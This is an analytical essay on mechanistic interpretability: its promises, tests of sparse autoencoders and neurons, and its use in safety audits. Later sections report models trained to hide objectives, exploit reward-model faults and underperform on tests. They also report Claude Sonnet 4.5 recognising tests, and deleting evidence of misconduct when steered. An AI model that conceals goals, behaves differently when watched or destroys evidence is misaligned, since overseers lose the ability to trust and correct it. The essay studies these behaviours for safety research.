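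If a model tells no lies in a million independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it lies less than about three times in a million. At a billion uses a day, that would still allow up to about 3,000 lies daily. Even this limit assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model cannot tell the two apart. Olah again suggested a complete list of features as a possible way around the problem, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative. It would also require solutions to both superposition and scale.

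In August Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied to hopes of this kind in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The post reviewed the main accounts of how interpretability would reduce risk and found most of them weak. Segerie particularly doubted that auditors could use it to detect deception in practice, and thought other approaches deserved more of the effort. This was partly an argument about priorities, so someone who gave Olah's goal, say, a 5 per cent chance of success could still disagree with Segerie if they thought nothing else could give the same assurance.

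### Deadlines and obstacles

In July 2023, OpenAI's new superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set out to solve alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) for AI much more capable than humans. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises the plan: within four years, build a trustworthy AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to solve the rest. Interpretability had a supporting role, since OpenAI wanted to automate the search for problems in a model's internals.

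Olah had described the main difficulty with this two months earlier. If people rely on AI to check whether AI is safe, they need a reason to trust the AI doing the checking. There may be ways around this, but he thought many would make interpretability likely to fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. He still saw a significant chance that automation would become very important, because it might be the only way to keep up with AI progress.

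The tone changed again in October 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) presented Anthropic's feature dictionary for a one-layer language model. Around its release, researchers described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as engineering rather than science. This was a diagnosis rather than a promise, but it would have encouraged anyone deciding whether to invest, because money and computers can usually overcome an engineering obstacle, while a scientific one may need a new idea. A one-layer model was weak evidence for this diagnosis. The result showed that the method could find features, but not how many a larger dictionary would miss, or whether people could trace how features interact across dozens of layers.

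Two months later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, described the research to the US Senate. His *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) repeated the hope of a code review almost word for word. In March, Anthropic had called the problem very difficult but "not as impossible as it might seem". Kaplan also called it very difficult, but wrote that "we are optimistic that it is tractable". He left out the earlier phrase "big, risky bet", the warning about superposition and the promise to change direction.

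The October result could explain the extra confidence, but Kaplan did not mention it. He cited progress in understanding memorisation and copying, much like the progress Anthropic had cited in March. The change in audience seems at least as likely to be the explanation. A short statement to politicians also has less room for qualifications, so it need not mean Kaplan had become more certain.

In 2024 Anthropic considered how interpretability might support a decision to release a dangerous model. Grosse's sketch of a safety case proposed something close to a procedure, which included monitoring features for harmful plans. Grosse wrote it for specialists, was frank about its weaknesses, and stopped well short of claiming that Anthropic could carry it out.

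### Amodei's brain scan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argued that many of the risks of AI come from not knowing how models work. Without that knowledge, nobody can rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or seek power. Nobody had caught a model doing so in a natural setting either, so the debate rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable. Amodei thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that could settle it.

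The essay makes three claims about the future that readers often treat as one. One is a long-run aspiration, with no date, to develop a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to lie and weaknesses that let users bypass its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct its training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and after treatment. Amodei thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic releases its most capable models.

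Anthropic's dated goal was narrower. It aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei stated this as an aim and gave no probability of success. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and measuring "most" requires knowing the total number of problems, including those nobody has found. The fairest test would probably use flaws planted by other people, because their number is known. But a method could do well on planted flaws and still miss the kinds that arise naturally.

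Amodei would "bet strongly" that, on its current path, the field will have a reliable way to diagnose problems "in even very advanced AI" within 5 to 10 years, which means between April 2030 and April 2035. He gave 2027 as a target, not a forecast. If a strong bet means 80 per cent by 2035, and the goal and the prediction describe about the same achievement, the chance of reaching it by 2027 must be below 80 per cent, and perhaps much lower.

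These dates are a problem for the essay's argument, because Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, the brain scan would come at least three years too late. He proposed export controls on chips to China, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. That would close the gap only if the scan arrived early or powerful AI arrived late. Both are possible, and Amodei gave 2026 as an early date, not a certain one. But the plan depends partly on lucky timing, and the 2027 goal looks like an attempt to reduce that dependence.

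Amodei's optimism rested on recent work. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace circuits. In one exercise, several teams had found a flaw deliberately planted in a model, some with help from interpretability tools. Amodei acknowledged in the essay that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3 per cent. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected there to be millions. He wrote that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", but also that a gap remained between theory and practical value.

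In a footnote, Amodei advised companies to be very hesitant about training models on interpretability results. He compared a scan to the test questions that researchers withhold from a model during training. If a company trains a model to look good on the scan, a good result is no longer much evidence that the model is safe. Even repeated scanning slowly leaks information into training, because developers adjust their methods in response to the results. This advice is in some tension with the third use Olah gave for interpretability in 2019, which was to train models on how they reach their answers, though Olah also saw this danger.

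The essay also urged academics and neuroscientists to join the field, and rival companies to spend more on it, warning them that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it. It said governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but should not yet require scans, because the methods were too immature for anyone to write a sensible law. Because the essay's promise came with a call for people and money, researchers and funders have more reason to remember it than a hedged paragraph in a technical paper.

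### The claims compared

The table covers the main claims. Some of the coding is a matter of judgement. Kaplan's statement, for example, expresses a hope, but with some of the confidence of a prediction. The last column gives a test that someone could run, whether or not the speaker proposed it.

| Date and speaker | Audience | Kind | Scope | Horizon | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Olah, reported by Hubinger | AI safety researchers | Hope | A whole network as faithful, readable code | None | Replace the network with the readable version and compare accuracy |
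| 2019, Olah, reported by Hubinger | AI safety researchers | Hope | Audits that reliably catch problems before release | None | Auditing games with planted flaws |
| 2020, Olah and colleagues | Machine learning researchers | Prediction | Similar features and circuits in different networks | None | Look for the same circuits in many networks |
| 2021, Elhage and colleagues | Machine learning researchers | Goal | Reverse-engineered transformers | None | Predict a large model's behaviour from the recovered program |
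| 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* | Machine learning researchers | Hope | A list of every feature, to help rule out harmful circuits | None | Try the method on networks whose features are known |
| March 2023, Anthropic | General public | Hope | A code review that finds dangers or guarantees safety | None | Planted flaws for the first part; no finite set of trials could confirm the second |
| March 2023, Anthropic | General public | Commitment | A change of direction if other work looks better | None | Compare priorities before and after contrary evidence |
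| May 2023, Olah | Researchers | Hope | Assurance that a model will never lie or manipulate | None | One deliberate lie by a model that passed would refute it |
| July 2023, OpenAI, in AXRP's summary | General public and possible recruits | Goal | Alignment of superintelligent AI | Four years, to mid-2027 | A working AI alignment researcher that experts trust |
| December 2023, Kaplan | US senators | Hope | The same code review, now "tractable" | None | As for March 2023 |
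| 2024, Grosse | AI safety specialists | Hope | A safety case for models capable of serious sabotage | None | Plant a harmful plan and see whether the monitored features activate |
| April 2025, Amodei | Public, researchers and governments | Hope | A brain scan for a wide range of problems | "Long-run" | Blind audits with many kinds of flaw |
| April 2025, Amodei | Public, researchers and governments | Goal | Reliable detection of most model problems | By 2027 | Blind audits with a pass mark set in advance |
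| April 2025, Amodei | Public, researchers and governments | Prediction | Reliable diagnosis of even very advanced AI | 2030 to 2035 | The same audits on the leading models of the time |
| April 2025, Amodei | Public, researchers and governments | Prediction | Scans as a key part of testing Anthropic's most capable models | None | Check what evidence the company uses in its release decisions |

Eight of the fifteen claims are hopes, and only three have a deadline. All three deadlines came from a chief executive or a company's announcement of a new team, and the technical papers gave none.

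Researchers described enormous ambitions and said they would probably, or at least quite possibly, fail, while executives described somewhat smaller ambitions with more confidence. Olah wanted assurance that a model would never lie, whereas Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect most problems. The difference in confidence fits Brown and Michael's observation that scientists sound surer when they are seeking support than when they are reporting results. Amodei and Kaplan are both scientists by training, so the difference has more to do with the occasion than with how much the speaker knew.

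The evidence for this pattern is limited. Most of the claims come from one company, and Amodei was writing two years after *Interpretability Dreams*, when there were more results to justify confidence. The two Anthropic statements of 2023 are a better comparison because they describe the same research in nearly the same words nine months apart, but they are only one pair.

Hedges also disappeared when other people repeated the claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, defined the field as one that "aims to completely specify a neural network's computation". This made a conditional goal from 2021 part of the field's definition, so any group that settled for less would seem to be leaving mechanistic interpretability rather than revising a hope. The 2021 paper still sets expectations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November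 2026) quoted its opening to judge Goodfire's new results on neurons. The quotation included the words "If this were possible", but the post's list of reasons based on it stated without qualification that interpretability "allows us to explain" why problematic behaviours occur.

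## Tests of whether a model can be taken apart completely

Nobody has produced a complete account of a large language model, and any forecast for the field depends on the reason. If the main tool, the sparse autoencoder, is at fault, a better tool could revive the goal of a complete account, and some researchers think the model's own neurons can serve as one. But the next tool will also fall short if the goal is out of reach. Most tests since early 2025 count against sparse autoencoders. There is less evidence about whether the goal is achievable, and it is mixed.

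### What training rewards in a sparse autoencoder

An SAE converts a list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*, most of them zero. It then multiplies each strength by the direction of its feature and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the copy. The second is a penalty for using many features. In some designs *S* adds up the strengths of the active features, and in others it counts them. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse copy.

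Suppose a small network stores colour in one activation and shape in another, and a picture of a red square produces (3, 4). Let *S* count features and let *λ* be 0.5. An SAE could describe the picture in at least three ways.

| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Square" | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| "Red" and "square" | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
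| "Red square" | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately. If red squares are common and the dictionary has room, training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will favour a single "red square" feature over separate features for "red" and "square". The SAE then reconstructs the network's activations perfectly but gives a wrong account of how the network works. Real SAEs have related faults. In feature absorption, for example, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover, which leaves unexplained gaps in the general feature.

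A small error can also hide a large loss in performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with an SAE's copy usually makes the model about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that such conversions to computing power are difficult to get right. It also covers only the SAEs of 2024. But tracing a circuit means inserting SAEs at many layers at once, which may degrade the model further.

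Two studies from early 2025 tested whether the features belong to the network at all. In one, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained models. This is less surprising given that even a random network passes along information about which words are in its input. But it means that finding many interpretable features is weak evidence that anyone has found what the network learned.

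Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features recurred across runs. This could mean that there is no true list of features, or that the true list is much longer than either dictionary. If the true list had a million entries and each SAE learned a random 131,000 of them, only about 13 per cent would recur. The low overlap therefore shows that these dictionaries are incomplete, but doesn't rule out a complete list.

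The interpretability scores are also flawed, because the average counts each feature equally. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the extreme example of an SAE in which nearly every feature stands for one particular pair of words, while a small remainder with no clear meaning does most of the reconstruction of the activations. The average feature would still look very interpretable. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active.

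### Comparisons with simpler tools

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical task. In March 2025 they reported how well SAE features detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. They expected a probe built from a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in its training data, and so to work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts.

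The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but just asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

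The most informative result came from training an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that hardly mattered until the prompts changed, so a safety team that checked only the familiar data would have missed the problem.

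A more charitable explanation for part of the result is that "harmful intent" is a loose human category that the model never treats as one concept. Even a perfect dictionary would then have no short description of it. Smith and colleagues consider this possible and think several causes probably contributed. The ordinary probe also benefited from the SAE. Through an SAE feature for question marks, the researchers discovered that all the questions in their data came from the harmless set, and they removed this clue before the comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have relied on punctuation.

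One task is weak evidence, but other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on a large collection of datasets, under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. Ordinary probes did better on average in every condition. SAE probes improved when they used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in a passage, but most of this advantage disappeared against an ordinary probe that could also use the whole passage.

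The same paper observes that earlier studies reporting success with SAEs each examined one example in detail, against baselines of varying rigour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. SAE researchers had measured much of their progress by that error.

Results on steering were similar. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested ways of making two Gemma models bring a chosen concept into their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, further training came second, and SAEs were not competitive. This may be partly due to the choice of features, since a feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model produce it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it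 will steer behaviour, so a benchmark that picks features by what activates them may underrate SAEs.

Not every test went against SAEs so clearly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for a model's internal representation of whether a question is answerable. Ordinary probes did better than SAEs on data like their training data, but both methods were erratic on four unfamiliar datasets. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* argues that most evaluations used clean labels and data that changed little, and may therefore understate how useful SAEs are in practice. Goodfire sells interpretability services, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument applies less to Google DeepMind's test, which changed the data on purpose.

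These comparisons show that SAEs lose information that matters, and that anyone with labelled examples of a danger can usually detect it more easily without an SAE. They don't show that probes offer more understanding than SAEs, because a probe can outperform an SAE in all of them without explaining anything. Google DeepMind's team decided to reduce its work on SAEs partly because of these results.

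### Tracing one answer at a time

A list of features would not explain how they produce an answer. Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most serious attempt to show this in a commercial model. The researchers built a substitute for the model in which sparse features replaced the neurons. They then drew an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. Points in the graph represent features, and arrows show how strongly each feature raises or lowers later ones. Extra points, called error nodes, represent whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. The researchers then changed features in the original model to check whether its answer changed as the graph implied.

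Anthropic reported that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying, so the share could well be lower for ordinary conversations.

The work was also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours for 50 words, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours, even if the effort grew no faster than the length. This is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, because AI agents can now do much of the reading. The error nodes are harder, because more labour does not explain a part of the computation that the substitute never reproduced.

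### Models built to be readable

Researchers can train a model to have simpler internal connections, rather than try to disentangle a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced the vast majority of a small language model's weights to zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then gave the model simple programming tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and removed every part that a task did not need.

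The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuits in an ordinary model of similar ability. Some were simple enough to describe from input to output. These descriptions are among the most complete explanations anyone has given of how a language model does something, and they count against the view that such explanations are impossible in principle.

The sparse models, however, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Leading models are thousands of times larger. A company could not adopt the method without giving up most of its models' ability, and the work on applying it to existing models was preliminary.

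Other designs may need less compute. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small sub-networks. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes the nonlinear step usually applied to its output. With the same amount of compute, this could improve both efficiency and interpretability. If that holds for very large models, companies would have a commercial reason to build interpretable ones, which would advance ambitious interpretability more than arguments about safety would.

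### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups challenged the belief that neurons are too muddled to study. If they are right, some of the failures above happened because researchers turned away from neurons unnecessarily.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". To test a candidate circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. For example, the full model might favour "are" over "is" by 5 points, and by 1 point when all the neurons are fixed at their averages. If the preference is 4.8 points when only the neurons outside the circuit are fixed, the circuit has a faithfulness of (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. The reverse test fixes only the circuit's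 neurons, which should ruin the model's performance.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, which made the circuits as compact as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured neurons after the layer had mixed their outputs together. Measuring before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model works out a state from a city and then names the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons. They worked on the model itself, so they had no error nodes from a substitute.

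In October 2026, Goodfire made the broadest claim. Neurons in recent language models can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata treats each neuron's two signs, or poles, as separate detectors. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks many jobs that seem unrelated grew out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

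Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the 90 per cent figure, because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Only a researcher who counts those as one job rather than three will find clean neurons nearly everywhere. The famous cat-and-car neuron has the same problem. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now contends that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. That is a better description than "cats and cars", but a researcher who looks for a common feature after seeing the examples will often find one.

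Predictions are a stronger test than labels. In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which made the model worse at predicting text. They then had another AI model fill in the missing activations using only a written description of the neuron. This undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions also helped an AI write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which vague descriptions would be unlikely to do.

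In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain how a neuron can respond to unrelated things and still have a consistent effect on a model's output. They studied what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

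Older evidence is less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that certain combinations of neurons explained AlexNet, an early image classifier, better than individual neurons did. The combinations captured more and were easier for people to understand. This fits Cammarata's view that old architectures were messier, but also the simpler view that some networks spread information across neurons more than others do.

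Clean neurons also don't rule out superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition and polysemanticity differ because a network could have readable features that do not line up with its neurons, without storing more features than it has room for. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, because it has to carry so much. She does not expect them to overlap in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. On this view, Goodfire could be right about neurons even if concepts still overlap in the residual stream.

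### Legible parts and an unexplained whole

Knowing what every neuron in a model detects doesn't explain what the model does with them all together. For example, one neuron might be active when the user mentions being a doctor, and another when the question concerns an overdose. Even if each neuron is only on or off, 20 of them can combine in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways, and the model's answer depends on the combination. The weights fully contain the information about how the model uses these combinations, but the weights are what we wanted to explain. Attention layers add to the difficulty because they move information between words, and most of the new results concern neurons outside those layers.

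Tests on whole models suggest that a large model needs many neurons for each token, even though most can be switched off. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in a model's expert neurons to zero for each token, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

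Both groups are describing the same tendency, and which number matters depends on the purpose. A small share makes it easier to find the neurons behind one behaviour, but explaining everything the model does requires dealing with the total, which grows. In the work of Arora and colleagues, 200 neurons can account for a choice between two verbs, while preserving a model's general ability takes tens or hundreds of thousands at every token.

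inneratom-ai raises a further doubt about models with many experts. In two of them, much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. It is unclear whether this applies to the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

Gabriel Goh's definition from 2019 still provides a good test of a complete account, which is to replace the network with the readable version and see whether it performs as well. Nobody has passed it on a large language model. The 73 per cent result comes from testing neurons individually. Replacing them all with their descriptions at once would let errors compound from layer to layer. Researchers could run this test now, and they would learn more from it than from another estimate of how many neurons are clean.

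Goodfire's essay divided researchers. According to *Media Monitor*, one called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on AxBench, thought it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. That figure depends entirely on how one measures understanding, so it is best read as a claim that an enormous amount of work remains. Nanda found the work interesting, but it did not change his views significantly. Cammarata himself said that it was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

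### How far the results support each safety use

There is fairly good evidence that interpretability tools can find problems, which is their least demanding use. An ordinary probe is usually better for finding a known danger with plenty of labelled examples. SAEs and neurons are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as when the question-mark feature exposed a fault that Google DeepMind's team had not suspected. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

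Explanation works for some narrow behaviours and fails for many others. In the strongest cases, such as subject-verb agreement, researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed as they expected. In a case closer to safety, Shone and Dunlap examined "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, here about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. A developer who looked only at the model's lower test scores could have believed that the knowledge was gone.

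None of the results comes close to assuring us that a model contains no harmful circuit. If 2 to 4 per cent of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model could not be explained, as Cammarata estimates for poles in Qwen3-32B, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained neurons would be at work on every token. That is more than enough to perform a dangerous computation. The percentage and the neuron count come from different models, and the real number could be much lower. But to argue that no harmful circuit exists, we would need that number to be close to zero, or we would need some other reason to think the unexplained neurons are harmless.

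Assurance also has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. testingthewaters asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would stay accurate on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and whether they predict behaviour any better than reading the prompt does. Using Google DeepMind's SAEs lowered a probe's score by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A description of a neuron could also be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, and a deceptive model would be most dangerous on inputs its developers had never checked.

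## What interpretability has done in audits, monitoring and investigations

A tool that explains only part of a model can still be useful if it catches problems that simpler methods miss. But investigators can already do a lot without looking at activations. They can question a model thousands of times, read the reasoning it writes before answering, or search its training data. Since 2025, researchers have compared these methods with interpretability in auditing games, and Anthropic has examined the internals of models it was about to release. Reading internals has helped most when investigators lacked the training data or couldn't trust what the model said, but in the broadest comparison so far, better prompting outperformed it.

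### The model with a hidden motive

In early 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them what to look for. The training, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), began with invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed faults in these programs, including the liking for chocolate in recipes mentioned earlier and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these faults and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor who notices the chocolate has found only a symptom of the secret objective, which is to do whatever the model thinks will score well.

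*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This is encouraging but weak evidence that reading a model's internals helps, because success on this model depended crucially on access to its training data. When Trenton Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained on data that lacked the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

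Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training their tools on generic text. Their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in writing, produced the success rate of 12 to 15 per cent mentioned earlier. SAEs made no reliable difference. But when the agents could search the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, a plain search did well and the descriptions added nothing. Agents with all of the training data did worse than agents with only the first stage, because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there. The descriptions did help the agents with all of the data.

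A company auditing its own model has the training data, so searching that data is the natural first step. The search worked here because someone had written documents describing the motive. If a motive arose from the training rewards instead, there might be no document to find, and reading the model's internals would then have a clearer advantage.

Even the 12 to 15 per cent may overstate how well the method works. The researchers read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model faults. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read, though they could try several.

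### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

To compare tools on more than one model, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

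With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without reading the target model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. With two similar tools, the agent succeeded 53.2 and 51.6 per cent of the time.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with conversation alone. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success overall, to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these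 false leads.

One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find it. But when the agent asked some of these models to write the user's next message, they wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. For another behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, SAE features raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts, while two of the prompting tools each raised them to 15.

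The comparison gave prompting an advantage, because the successful black-box tools used a second model to generate new inputs, while the SAEs and most other white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts. Without the second model, the same black-box tools did no better than conversation. A white-box tool that chose its own inputs might also do much better. The agent also failed to use good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger agent might have followed up on those features and found it.

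On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points. A model that had learned to hide its aims well might be more like these than the easy ones. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations. White-box methods could help more in other cases. In a 2025 auditing game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

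### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The best-known practical use of interpretability concerns a suspiciously good test result. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which documents the developer's tests of the model, describes 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window when nobody would log the deletion. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but over 80 per cent of the time it wrote that it might be in a test.

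Anyone who read the transcripts could therefore see a reason to doubt the result, but not whether the model would have behaved worse if it had not recognised the test. To find out, Anthropic looked for directions in the activations that seemed to represent this recognition. Some were SAE features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Four came from a simpler method, in which the researchers recorded the model's activations on the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario", recorded them again with "real" in place of "fictional", and subtracted one from the other. They then steered the model away from each direction while it worked through the scenarios.

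Steering with each direction reduced the model's written remarks about tests. With some directions, the model also misbehaved, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios. Any steering this strong could have disrupted the model's good behaviour, so the researchers also steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength. These had less effect on the remarks and produced no misbehaviour.

The 8 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because it was the largest effect among many directions, most of which gave between 0 and 5 per cent. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when these models misbehave without steering. A direction might also combine recognition of a test with ethical restraint, though Anthropic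 thought this unlikely because its sentence pairs did not mention good or bad behaviour.

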